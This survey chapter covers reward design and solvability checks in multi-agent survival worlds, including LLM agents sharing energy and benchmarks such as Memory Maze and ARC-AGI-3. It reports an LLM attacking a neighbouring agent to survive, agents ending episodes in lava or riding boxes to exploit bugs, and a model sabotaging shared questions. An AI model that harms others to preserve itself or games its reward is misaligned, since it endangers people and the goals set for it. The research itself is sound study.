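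Earlier versions of Neural MMO gave agents a broad survival objective. In a competition held before version 2.0, even the best entries didn't learn to use all the game's systems, and agents on the same team specialised very little. Suárez and colleagues suspect that such a broad objective always favours a few dominant strategies, though they didn't test this. By contrast, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020) had reported in *Neural MMO v1.3* that simple learning methods produced specialised behaviour. But the two findings come from different versions of the game, and agents may adopt different ways of living without dividing up the work within a team.

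Version 2.0 lets users set tasks for individual agents or teams. A task's condition returns a number between 0 and 1, so an agent can earn some reward for partial progress. One condition requires a certain number of teammates to have a full set of equipment of a given level, which can require several professions in different parts of the map. Even with a large population, the designers needed to move from survival alone, as in Avalon, towards milestones like Crafter's.

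### Language models that run out of energy

When a language model runs an agent, a designer can change the agent's goal by changing a sentence in its instructions. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) uses this to separate the effects of an agent's instructions from the effects of its needs. Five small language models, with four to nine billion parameters, share an environment for up to 30 rounds. They use energy for all the text they generate, and larger models use more for the same amount of text. They gain energy by answering exam questions. A model that runs out of energy shuts down until another model donates some.

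The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own energy in one condition and the group's total energy in the other. They ran both conditions with the same five random seeds, so that the models had the same questions to choose from. They then changed one rule at a time. The table shows the largest share of actions that any model used for donations.

| Version of the world | Goal: own energy | Goal: the group's energy |
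|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 29% |
| Same price for all models | 0% | 0% |
| No discussion before acting | 1% | 13% |
| No memory of earlier rounds | 1% | 16% |
| Half as many questions | 0% | 24% |

When every model used energy at the same rate, none ran out, and none donated even when the goal was the group's total. Frequent donations therefore depended on both the instruction and a teammate in need. Models could also use a little energy to spoil a question for everyone else. Only one model did so, four times in all, and only when its goal was its own energy.

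The donations achieved little. Most went to the two largest models, which spent energy fastest. The average number of rounds each model stayed active, summed across models, was about 109 out of a possible 150 with the selfish goal and 112 with the group goal. The larger models stayed active longer with the group goal, but the most generous small model shut down in two of the five runs, which it had never done with the selfish goal.

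A model's behaviour without a goal can still depend on how the prompt describes the situation, so removing the goal doesn't reveal what the model "really" wants. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave models no objective and placed them in pairs with little energy and no food in reach. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked its neighbour in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, shared energy in 83.3%. Adding one sentence that told the models they were players in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model.

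Masumori and Ikegami see evidence of a survival instinct here. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with or without the extra sentence. But in another model, the behavior largely disappeared when the prompt mentioned a game, which looks more like a response to wording than an instinct. In a second test, Masumori and Ikegami told models to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always headed for it when the path was safe, but did so in only a third of trials when the path crossed deadly poison. The poison made the difference, but the test doesn't show why. The prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would soon die, so the model might have turned back because it expected to die before reaching the treasure.

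### Is it cooperation or only the reward?

A sceptic could say the cooperation in these worlds is a by-product of the reward rule. In Craftax-Coop, the Miner shares in the reward when the Warrior makes a stone sword, so handing over stone is just another way for the Miner to earn points. The Energy Society supports this view, because donations almost vanished when the models' goal was their own energy.

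Taken broadly, the objection applies to everything agents learn from reward, including hunting and digging. It matters more when someone concludes from a high rate of trading that the agents will keep helping after helping is no longer rewarded, or will help a stranger. Shared reward doesn't support either conclusion. Some designers build another agent's needs into the reward, but that doesn't support them either, because it also rewards helping.

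The borrowed crafting tables are a different case. Ye and colleagues' agents each earned their own reward and got none for helping others. They still benefited from one another, because a table stays where an agent puts it, so others can use it. The sceptic is right that no agent needed to intend this help, which was a by-product of how the world works.

Changing an agent's partners, as Tessera and colleagues did in their prediction game, would be a harder test of what it has learned. In Craftax-Coop, a researcher could pair a Warrior with a Miner from a separate training run. If the Warrior still got its stone, the agents would have learned to answer requests in general, rather than only to work with the teammates they had trained with.

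## How are several goals combined into one reward?

An agent in a survival world may need food and water and may also have a partner to feed, but most learning algorithms accept only one number as the reward for each step. The designer must decide how to combine the goals into that number, and some common choices leave the agent with only one goal.

### Why a weighted sum can drop a goal

The simplest rule multiplies the amount of each good by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose an agent has 200 steps to gather food and water, and each trip brings back one unit. A trip to the bushes for food takes 4 steps, and a trip to the river for water takes 10. The agent can't die of hunger or thirst.

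| Plan | Food | Water | Sum, equal weights | Sum, water worth 3 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only food | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only water | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Half the time on each | 25 | 10 | 35 | 55 | 15.8 |

With equal weights, the agent does best by never drinking. If the designer raises the weight on water to 3, the agent does best by never eating. At a weight of 2.5, both of these plans tie with the mixed plan of eating and drinking, so no weight makes the mixed plan the single best one.

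When goals are combined in a weighted sum, sometimes no choice of weights lets a compromise match the highest score. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that equal weights favour an outcome of 10 for one goal and 0 for the other over an outcome of 4 for each. If the agent can also get 0 and 10, no other weights make the balanced outcome win, because when the weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided outcomes always scores at least 5 and the balanced one always scores 4. The balanced outcome is still a reasonable choice, since neither alternative is better on both goals. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, treat this as a general limit of weighted sums.

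Fan and colleagues saw the same thing in learning agents. In one of their grid worlds, a taxi earns a separate reward for each of several routes and can carry one passenger at a time. They searched many combinations of weights for these rewards and found none that made the taxi serve every route. The agent with the best weights made the most deliveries overall by sticking to the shortest trips. In another world, the agent collected gold, gems and swords, and with equal rewards it mostly neglected the swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems.

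Making thirst fatal would partly fix the rule, because an agent that never drank would die and collect no more food. But the agent would still have no reason to drink more than it needed to survive.

### Diminishing returns, thresholds and strict priority

One remedy is to make each extra unit of a good worth less than the one before, as the geometric mean in the table does. For two goods, it is the square root of their product, so a plan that leaves out either good scores zero. The choice of units also doesn't affect how plans rank. If the designer counted each unit of water as 50, every plan's geometric mean would rise by the same factor, and the mixed plan would still win. In the world with swords, Fan and colleagues found that an agent trained on the geometric mean kept roughly the same balance of resources after they changed the value of a sword.

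This remedy makes learning harder. The value of a drink now depends on how much the agent has already drunk and eaten, so the agent must keep track of its past rewards. Fan and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in every such problem, even when the environment has no randomness.

The designer must also decide whether to take the geometric mean within each episode or of the averages across episodes. Suppose an agent flips a coin at the start of each episode, then gathers only food or only water. Every episode leaves one need entirely unmet, but the averages look balanced because the agent gathers plenty of both over many episodes. Fan and colleagues therefore score each episode first and average afterwards, which is computationally harder.

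A threshold is a more abrupt form of diminishing returns. The designer might reward water at the full rate up to a certain level and give no reward beyond it. Crafter rewards only the first unlock of each achievement, so its threshold is one.

With strict priority, the agent compares plans by the most important goal and uses the second goal only to break ties. If food comes before water and both levels are whole numbers from 0 to 9, the score 10 × food + water ranks plans this way. If food can take any value between 0 and 1, no single score can. Each food level would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the possible water levels, and the line doesn't have room for that many separate stretches. Even with whole numbers, the formula can break strict priority when outcomes are uncertain. A 20% chance of one more unit of food adds 2 to the average score, so the agent would give it up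 for three units of water.

Strict priority can also leave the second goal with no influence, because an agent can nearly always improve the first one a little. Designers can avoid this by adding a threshold. The agent then puts food and water first only until both reach a safe level, and after that it can collect gold.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (October 2026) uses a weighted sum to get close to strict priority when training language models to search for information. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 and adds a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding useful documents on the way. A fully correct answer therefore always beats a completely wrong one, but an answer that scores 0.6 with the full bonus beats one that scores 0.8 with no bonus. Although the bonus makes the ranking imperfect, it gives the model something to learn from when all its attempts at a question get the same answer score.

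### Paying for the relief of a need

Homeostatic reward takes its idea from the way living bodies keep quantities such as water and temperature near a set point. The designer chooses a set point for each need and measures how far the agent is from all of them together. This measure is the drive, D. One simple version adds up the squared gaps:

$$D_t = \sum_i (h_i^* - h_{i,t})^2, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

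Here $h_{i,t}$ is the level of need i at step t and $h_i^*$ is its set point. The agent earns reward when its drive falls and loses reward when its drive rises. Keramati and Gutkin developed this approach in the 2010s.

Suppose both set points are 1, and the agent has food at 0.9 and water at 0.3. The squared gaps are 0.01 and 0.49. Raising food by 0.1 closes the first gap and earns 0.01. Raising water by 0.1 shrinks the second gap from 0.7 to 0.6 and earns 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. Because water earns 13 times as much reward as the same amount of food, a longer walk to the river can be worthwhile. If food is already at 1, raising it to 1.1 loses 0.01, because the level is then 0.1 above the set point.

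Without the squares, the drive would be the plain sum of the gaps, so a gain of 0.1 would earn 0.1 for either need. Below the set points, the rule would again be an ordinary weighted sum.

It may seem that an agent could earn more by repeatedly starving itself and then eating, since relief pays. The discounted return shows that it can't. Every drive after the first appears twice in the sum, once as the result of one step and once as the starting point of the next:

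$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 + \sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^t D_t - \sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

$$= D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1} D_t.$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, its drive at the start, so it can raise its return only by keeping later drives small, which means keeping its needs near their set points. If it lets its water run down, the gap lowers its return at every step until it drinks. This works only if the discount factor is below 1. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of T steps add up to $D_0 - D_T$, so the agent could go thirsty for most of the episode without lowering its return, as long as it drank just before the end.

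The derivation also assumes that the agent's life never ends. If the episode stops at step T, the return is the same as if every need had stayed at its final level forever. An agent that dies with a full stomach therefore loses nothing by dying, and may even gain, since a living agent gets hungry again. So this rule alone doesn't stop agents from using lava to end the episode, as they learned to do in Craftax-Classic. A designer could prevent this by penalizing death, as researchers did there, or by setting the drive at death to a very high value.

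Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from survival itself, which is also Avalon's single objective. The chance of surviving a whole episode is the product of the chances of surviving each step. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the reward at each step can be the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. (Strictly, maximising the average of this sum maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall chance.) Yoshida tested the rule on an agent with a battery in a 3-by-3 grid. If E is the battery level in percent, the chance of surviving a step is

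$$\exp\left(-\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}\right),$$

and its logarithm is −(E − 60)²/1000. This is a squared gap from a set point of 60%.

Yoshida criticises earlier survival agents because their designers made up reward functions that didn't guarantee survival, but he chose this survival formula by hand too. It gives the agent a 41% chance of surviving a step with the battery at 30%, but only a 20% chance with a full battery, which is hard to justify for a real battery. With this approach, the designer has to decide how dangerous each level is instead of how much each need is worth, which is an improvement if someone can measure the danger.

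### One network or one for each need

A designer can also leave the needs separate until the agent chooses an action. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two approaches in a grid with four resources, each concentrated in its own area. The agent saw the nine cells around it and its four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 per step. Resources never ran out, but while the agent stayed with one, its other levels dropped.

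One agent was a single neural network trained on a reward that combined all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, each trained on the reward for one need. Each of these four networks estimated how good every move would be for its need, and the agent took the move with the highest sum of estimates. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters and learned during a single run of 30,000 steps.

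The single network needed a long period of random moves at the start to do well. The agent with four networks did at least as well as the best single networks after only one step of this forced exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network's choices help the others explore. When thirst determines the action and the agent walks to the water, the network for food learns about places it would never have led the agent to visit.

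Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, far above its set point, so the agent could not change it. The four-network agent kept the other three levels in balance, but the single-network agent got much worse at controlling them and did not clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain part of this difference. The single network's drive was the square root of the sum of the gaps raised to the fourth power. Each small network's drive was its own gap squared. Suppose one of the three remaining gaps shrinks from 1 to 0.9 while the other two are zero. The small network for that need receives a reward of 0.19, whatever happens to the fourth level. Before the change, the single network also received 0.19 for this improvement. After it, the fourth gap of 15 adds 50,625 to the total under the square root, and the reward falls below 0.001. The single network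 therefore had almost no reward for looking after its other needs. A plain sum of squares wouldn't have this effect, so testing the single network with that formula would show how much of the benefit comes from having separate networks.

### When the agent can't sense every need equally well

Any rule for weighing needs depends on the agent having a reasonable estimate of each need's size. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) studied agents with limited ability to sense their own bodies. AffectWorld, their environment, is a 6-by-6 grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. The agent dies if its food or water level reaches zero. Its air level falls while it stands on water, but running out of air isn't lethal. A fourth signal carries no information. An agent survives an episode if it stays alive for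 60 steps.

These agents use active inference rather than learning from a reward. They choose actions they expect to bring their observations closer to preferred ones, in this case observations of a body with every need met. All the agents had the same preferences and planning method, and differed only in how they divided their attention among the four signals. An agent that divided its attention evenly read each signal correctly 65% of the time. The attentive agent read the signal for whichever need it believed was most urgent with 90% accuracy, and the other three with about 57%.

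The attentive agent survived 41.4% of episodes, and the agent that spread its attention evenly survived 19.9%. An agent that paid most attention to its least urgent need survived somewhere between 11% and 18%, so uneven attention did not help by itself. An agent with a perfect model of the world survived only about 66% of episodes.

These averages cover 11 maps, with 32 repetitions of 100 episodes on each, but results differed greatly between maps. No agent survived on the maps with the most distant resources. On easy maps where hunger was the main danger, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as one that switched between needs. When food and water took turns as the more urgent need, switching raised survival by 23.5 percentage points. The researchers wrote the switching rule, so the study shows that such a rule is useful but not that an agent would learn it.

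### Adding a partner's need

A drive can include the needs of another agent. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a small environment modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the Partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low unless it is fed, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

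The researchers varied two things separately. The Possessor could either see the Partner's energy or not, and its drive was either its own alone or

$$D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}.$$

The Possessor learned to share food only when the Partner's need was part of its own drive. Seeing the Partner's energy alone didn't lead it to share. When it had the drive and could also see the Partner's energy, it passed food more selectively, when the Partner was low. Otherwise, with the drive alone, it passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed any.

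In this world, the drive is about 2.94 higher at low energy than at high energy. When the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy, passing the food lowers the Possessor's drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47. It also brings a 10% chance that the Possessor's own energy drops, which raises its drive by 0.29 on average. The reduction is larger, so the Possessor passes the food. If the Partner's need had no weight, passing the food would only raise the Possessor's expected drive.

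Homeostatic reward gives a well-fed agent no reason to prolong its episode, as in the earlier example of the agent that dies with a full stomach. A well-fed Possessor therefore had no selfish reason to feed the Partner, even though doing so could have kept the episode going.

Animals can't read one another's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward "expression", five numbers calculated from its energy with a fixed formula. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied this to the Partner. In a version where the Possessor had to carry food across five positions, the pair lasted about 350 steps when it only observed the Partner's state, about 2,150 when the Partner's inferred need was part of its drive, and between 2,600 and 2,800 with both. Results varied widely between runs, so the difference between the last two conditions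 is less certain than the difference between either of them and the first.

### Penalties for too much as well as too little

Most games reward agents for getting more. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) extended the code of *AI Safety Gridworlds* to build small worlds that test whether agents can learn when to stop. They ran their tests on 5-by-5 maps. In one world, the agent loses points if it eats too little or too much, and another world also penalizes drinking too little or too much. Later worlds add gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit, though the designer can make each additional piece worth less.

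The worlds record a separate score for each goal. Pihlakas and Pyykkö argue that adding the scores would be right only if the goods were what economists call perfect substitutes, meaning one could fully replace another, but food can't replace water. Left and right shoes are at the other extreme, since extra left shoes are almost worthless without right ones. Pihlakas and Pyykkö suggest treating food and water as safety goals that take priority over gold until they reach a threshold.

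So far, the only reported results are for an agent that moves at random and one that follows handwritten rules. The problems in these worlds are clear, but the results don't show how learning agents handle them.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), a follow-up, gave similar problems, without a map, to two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps for each task. At every step, the model received the current levels and a separate reward for each goal, and replied with the amounts to consume. Both models mostly succeeded when they had to keep one need near its target. When there were two independent needs, they often managed well at first and then began to increase the level of one without limit.

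In one run, GPT-4o mini repeatedly raised its consumption for the second need until it was taking 325 units in a single step. By then the level was 10,984 above a target of 100. That step earned 325 points for consumption and incurred 109,840 points in penalties, both visible to the model.

Another task had no upper limit but gave diminishing returns on each goal, so an even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon began putting all ten of its units per step into the first goal. It ended with totals of 1,076 for the first goal and 154 for the second. The reward formula gives about 254 points for gathering those amounts and about 337 for an even split of the same total. The task also penalized imbalance, and by the end this penalty had reached 460 points per step, while each step's gathering earned less than one point.

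The models had not been trained on these rewards, so their failures don't show that the reward formulas were bad. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other untested explanations, that the models may have been copying the pattern of their own earlier replies. An explicit hint about balance improved results in the second task but didn't prevent all failures. The researchers picked these runs as illustrations and give no overall failure rates, and the models are now old. Both models were given each goal's reward as a separate number, but that alone didn't make them balance the goals.

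### Does the variety have to be in the reward?

Combining goals might be unnecessary if a rich enough environment made one simple reward sufficient. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of their examples is an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible in a complex environment, it may have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

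Vamplew and colleagues reply that one number isn't enough. They accept that it may be enough for an agent to learn knowledge or imitation, but they think other abilities, such as social intelligence, involve trading off several goals. Their case rests partly on the limits of weighted sums. This criticism is fair, since Silver and colleagues mention weighted combinations as one way to express several goals. But a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Homeostatic reward, for example, still gives an agent reason to look after both food and water. Of the alternatives above, only strict priority between finely graded goals can't be turned into one number.

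Their argument about changing goals is harder to answer. Suppose a designer trains an agent on a reward that combines food and water, and later decides that water matters twice as much. The agent has learned only what each action is worth in total, so it has to relearn. An agent that has learned separate values for food and water can reweigh them immediately. Separate values also make it easier to find out why an agent did something, because a person can see which goal it sacrificed for another.

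Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have many drives. Silver and colleagues could use the same example, since evolution produced those drives by selecting only for reproduction. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on one reward might similarly develop its own internal rewards, but they think it more practical for designers to build in several goals than to wait for this to happen.

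Their last objection is that an agent rewarded for collecting as many pebbles as possible is unsafe, because it has no reason ever to stop, whatever that does to everything else. This danger seems to depend more on whether each goal has a point of "enough" than on how many goals there are. An agent rewarded only for keeping its water near a set point has no use for unlimited water, even though it has a single reward. The runaway language models showed that having several goals doesn't remove the danger by itself.

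Experiments in rich worlds partly support both sides. Agents in hide-and-seek learned to use tools with only a simple reward, but agents given the broad goal of survival left much of Neural MMO unused.

Yoshida and Man's partner experiments test the question more directly. In one version, both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. A selfish agent had something to gain from a healthy partner, but the agents didn't learn to help until the researchers put the partner's need in the reward. A longer training run with a selfish reward might still have produced helping. Accidents were rare, at one in 2,000 steps for each agent, so the benefit of a healthy partner came late and seldom.

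## How can a designer show that a complex world is solvable?

Researchers often can't tell whether longer training in a complex world would have changed a result, as with Yoshida and Man's selfish agents. An agent that succeeds in a simple world may have found a shortcut. A complex world closes many shortcuts, but an agent that fails there may be too weak, may have trained too briefly, or may have received the reward too rarely to learn from it. The task may also be impossible, perhaps because of an unnoticed bug. Each rule a designer adds to close a shortcut makes such a bug more likely.

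### What a run of failures shows

Suppose that making a tool takes six steps, and that an untrained agent gets each step right by chance in one episode out of ten. If the steps are independent, the share of episodes in which it gets all six right is

$$0.1^6 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. If only the finished tool earns a reward, an agent that trains for 100,000 episodes has less than a 10% chance of ever receiving it. If every step earns a reward, as in Crafter, the agent gets its first reward after about ten episodes. The tool is equally possible to make in both versions.

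Suppose the designer tests a trained agent 300 times and it never succeeds. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, the designer can't rule out a success rate of about 1%. In general, n failures without a success rule out only rates above about 3/n, so it would take three million failures to lower that limit to one in a million. Even then, the limit would apply only to this agent, and a better one might succeed every time.

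A single success proves that the task is possible. The designer should still look at how the agent succeeded, because it may have used a bug, as the seekers in hide-and-seek did when they rode on boxes.

### Three claims in the word "solvable"

A person who calls a world solvable may be making any of three claims:

- A solution exists, meaning that some sequence of actions reaches the goal.
- The agent's observations are enough, meaning that some policy can reach the goal using only what the agent sees and remembers.
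- The agent can learn such a policy with a given training method and a given number of steps.

Suppose a treasure lies behind one of ten identical doors, and opening a wrong door ends the episode. A solution exists, because an agent that knows the right door always succeeds. But an agent that has to guess succeeds only 10% of the time, however long it trains. If the designer adds a sign at the entrance that shows the number of the right door, the agent's observations give it enough information to succeed every time. The agent must still learn to read the sign and remember the number, which may take more training than the designer can run.

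Let $V_{\text{state}}$ be the best return for a policy that sees the full state of the world, $V_{\text{obs}}$ the best return for a policy that sees only the agent's observations, and $V_{\text{learned}}$ the return of the trained agent. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$V_{\text{state}} - V_{\text{learned}} = (V_{\text{state}} - V_{\text{obs}}) + (V_{\text{obs}} - V_{\text{learned}}).$$

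The first bracket is the value lost because information is hidden from the agent, which training cannot recover. The second is the value the agent could still gain from better training. Designers rarely know $V_{\text{obs}}$, but the value achieved by any player that uses only the agent's observations is a lower bound on it.

The usual checks support different claims:

| Check | What a success supports | What it leaves open |
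|---|---|---|
| A scripted solver that reads the game's internal state | A solution exists | Whether the agent's observations are enough |
| A trained agent that receives the hidden state | A solution exists, and the training method can learn it when nothing is hidden | Whether the agent's observations are enough |
| A person who sees only what the agent sees | A solution exists, and the observations are enough | Whether an agent without the person's experience can learn it |
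| A ladder of easier versions | The agent can learn the versions it passes | Whether the hardest version has a solution |

A scripted solver gives stronger evidence that a world is solvable if it uses only the agent's own observations. When maps are procedurally generated, a recorded win covers only one map, so the designer has to run the solver on every map or show that the generator always puts the necessary resources within reach. Where agents keep failing, a human win can show that the task is possible. For instance, a skilled person can finish Craftax, so its deepest floors must be possible to complete.

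A ladder of easier versions helps reveal a broken reward rule or faulty controls, which would usually spoil the easy versions too. A designer could also start some episodes partway through the task. In the six-step example, with five steps already done, an untrained agent would finish the tool about 30 times in 300 attempts, enough to show that the last step works. Checking every step this way takes a few thousand attempts rather than millions. It doesn't prove that an agent can complete all six steps in one episode, though, because the agent might run out of food before the sixth.

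### Testing agents with and without the ability

A world can be solvable and still not require the ability that its designer had in mind. To check both, a designer can compare agents with and without the ability, as in the earlier tests of blind agents. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The agent without the ability fails | The agent without the ability succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent with the ability succeeds** | The world is solvable and appears to need the ability | The world is solvable, but it has a shortcut |
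| **The agent with the ability fails** | The task may be impossible, too hard to learn, or beyond both agents for some other reason | The world is solvable without the ability, and having it may have made training harder |

The StarCraft maps where blind teams matched sighted ones are solvable worlds with a shortcut. An agent can do worse with an extra ability because a larger network can be harder to train. In Tessera and colleagues' prediction game, blind agents with a memory network scored slightly lower than those without one.

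Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2025), in *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, applied both sides of this test to MIKASA-Robo, 32 tasks in which a simulated robot arm works at a table. In one task, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps. The cube disappears for five steps, then three, five or nine cubes of different colours appear, and the robot has to pick the colour it saw. In another, mugs cover a ball and the robot has to touch the right mug.

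To show that the tasks were solvable, the researchers used PPO to train an agent without memory and gave it the full state of the simulation, including what a robot would normally have to remember. They report that this shows a 100% success rate is possible in every task. They then trained two agents that received only camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, one without memory and one with an LSTM, a common type of memory network.

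With three cubes, the agent with memory did better than the one without it, as the designers had intended. With five or nine cubes, both agents' success rates fell almost to zero. The success with the full state shows that the task was possible. The observations also contained enough information to solve it, since the cube is visible for five steps. A policy that solves the task from observations therefore exists, but the agent with the LSTM failed to learn it.

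Its memory may not be the only reason. A robot that reliably touched one of the five cubes at random would succeed 20% of the time, so a rate near zero suggests that the agents weren't managing even that. The reward also mattered. These agents were rewarded for making progress, and when the researchers rewarded only success, both failed even with three cubes.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the problem of finding rewards by training five other kinds of agent on 1,000 successful runs of each task, which they had recorded from agents with access to the hidden facts. None of the five solved most of the tasks, although two were built to use a long history. None could solve the tasks that required remembering several things or their order.

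The three-cube version also had a possible shortcut. OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions, had no record of earlier steps. It picked the right cube in 59% of trials when it chose eight actions at a time, but in only 21% when it chose four, which is below the 33% expected from guessing. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that a model can avoid the need for memory by planning a long series of actions from an early cue. Tests with more cubes revealed a weakness that the three-cube version alone would have hidden. Choosing eight actions at a time, the model succeeded in only 16% of trials with five cubes and 6% with nine, which is no better than guessing.

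### Memory Maze and the cost of hidden information

An older benchmark, Memory Maze, combined an agent that saw everything, a human player and mazes of four increasing sizes. Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner designed it to make memory the main difficulty (*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, 2022). Each episode takes place in a new maze with three to six coloured objects. The agent has a first-person view whose border colour shows which object to find. It earns +1 for reaching that object and then has to find another. The walls and objects stay in place during the episode, so an agent that remembers them can take short routes.

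The designers also tried to avoid shortcuts found in older tests. In DMLab, a set of three-dimensional tasks, an agent can use the skyline in the background to work out where it is without remembering how it got there.

The table shows the average number of objects found per episode. The oracle sees the whole maze from the start and takes the shortest path. Episodes are longer in larger mazes, so scores can rise with maze size.

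| Player | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Dreamer, with improved memory training | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, also trained to predict where objects are | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

Dreamer here is a version of DreamerV2, the agent from Hafner's Crafter experiments, and IMPALA is an agent that learns without a model of the world. The human scores come from one person who had played first-person computer games, so they show what is possible but not how well people do in general. The player found objects faster as each episode went on, which suggests that remembering the maze was important.

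In the largest maze, IMPALA scored 70 points less than the oracle. The human player, who also had to explore the maze, scored 67.7, which was 20 points less than the oracle. Hidden information therefore explains at most 20 points of IMPALA's gap, and inadequate training explains at least 50. Training for 400 million steps instead of 100 million recovered some of those points and brought IMPALA's score to 27.7, but its progress was flattening out.

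The last row of the table helps explain the rest. Pasukonis and colleagues also trained Dreamer to predict where the objects were, and its score in the 11×11 maze rose from 31.4 to 44.5, about the same as the human's. The network could evidently keep track of the objects there, but its ordinary training hadn't taught it to. In the largest maze, this added prediction task helped much less. These agents date from 2022, so we can't judge current agents by these scores.

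### ARC-AGI-3 and the human check

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that test whether a player can work out unfamiliar rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes both automatic checks and tests with people.

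The developers recorded winning runs and replayed them to check that the games still worked. They also ran random play for up to a million steps and required that it never beat any level except the first. A program then tried the available actions from each state it reached and built a map of the states that followed. A complete map shows for certain whether a level can be won and gives the exact odds of winning by chance. In larger levels, the program can only estimate those odds. The developers allowed at most one win in 10,000 random attempts, but they were more lenient with first levels, which serve as tutorials. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

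Ten members of the public then tried each game without instructions. The developers kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first encounter with it. If fewer did, the developers watched recordings to see where people had got stuck, and revised the game. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this procedure. A forum user, momom2, calls the comparison with AI scores "basically p-hacking", partly because two successes in ten are enough. The user has a point, because even if each person had only a 10% chance of completing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten would complete it would be 26%.

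Success rates varied widely across the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. Across all 25 games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A typical person would therefore fail many of these games, and the private games are supposed to be harder. But these failures don't affect the claim that the games are solvable, because one honest win is enough to prove that a game can be solved.

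The scoring also makes it hard to tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. For each level, it divides the median number of actions among people who completed the level by the number the agent took, then squares the result. An agent that takes twice the human median gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times the median would get 1%. To save money, testers stop an agent at five times the median, when completing the level would score only 4%.

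The best scores on one set of 55 private games rose quickly in 2026:

| When | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | official | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official | 30.2% |
| After July | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| After July | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

By March, tests with people had already shown that the games were neither broken nor impossible, as a reader might have suspected from the AI scores alone. Later in the year, GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra also took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels when it used the Provider Adapter.

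The models' higher scores may not come only from getting better at unfamiliar problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, so its training could have included similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over the previous Opus model, and it scored lower than that model when one of the games combined rules in a less familiar way. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training data contained.

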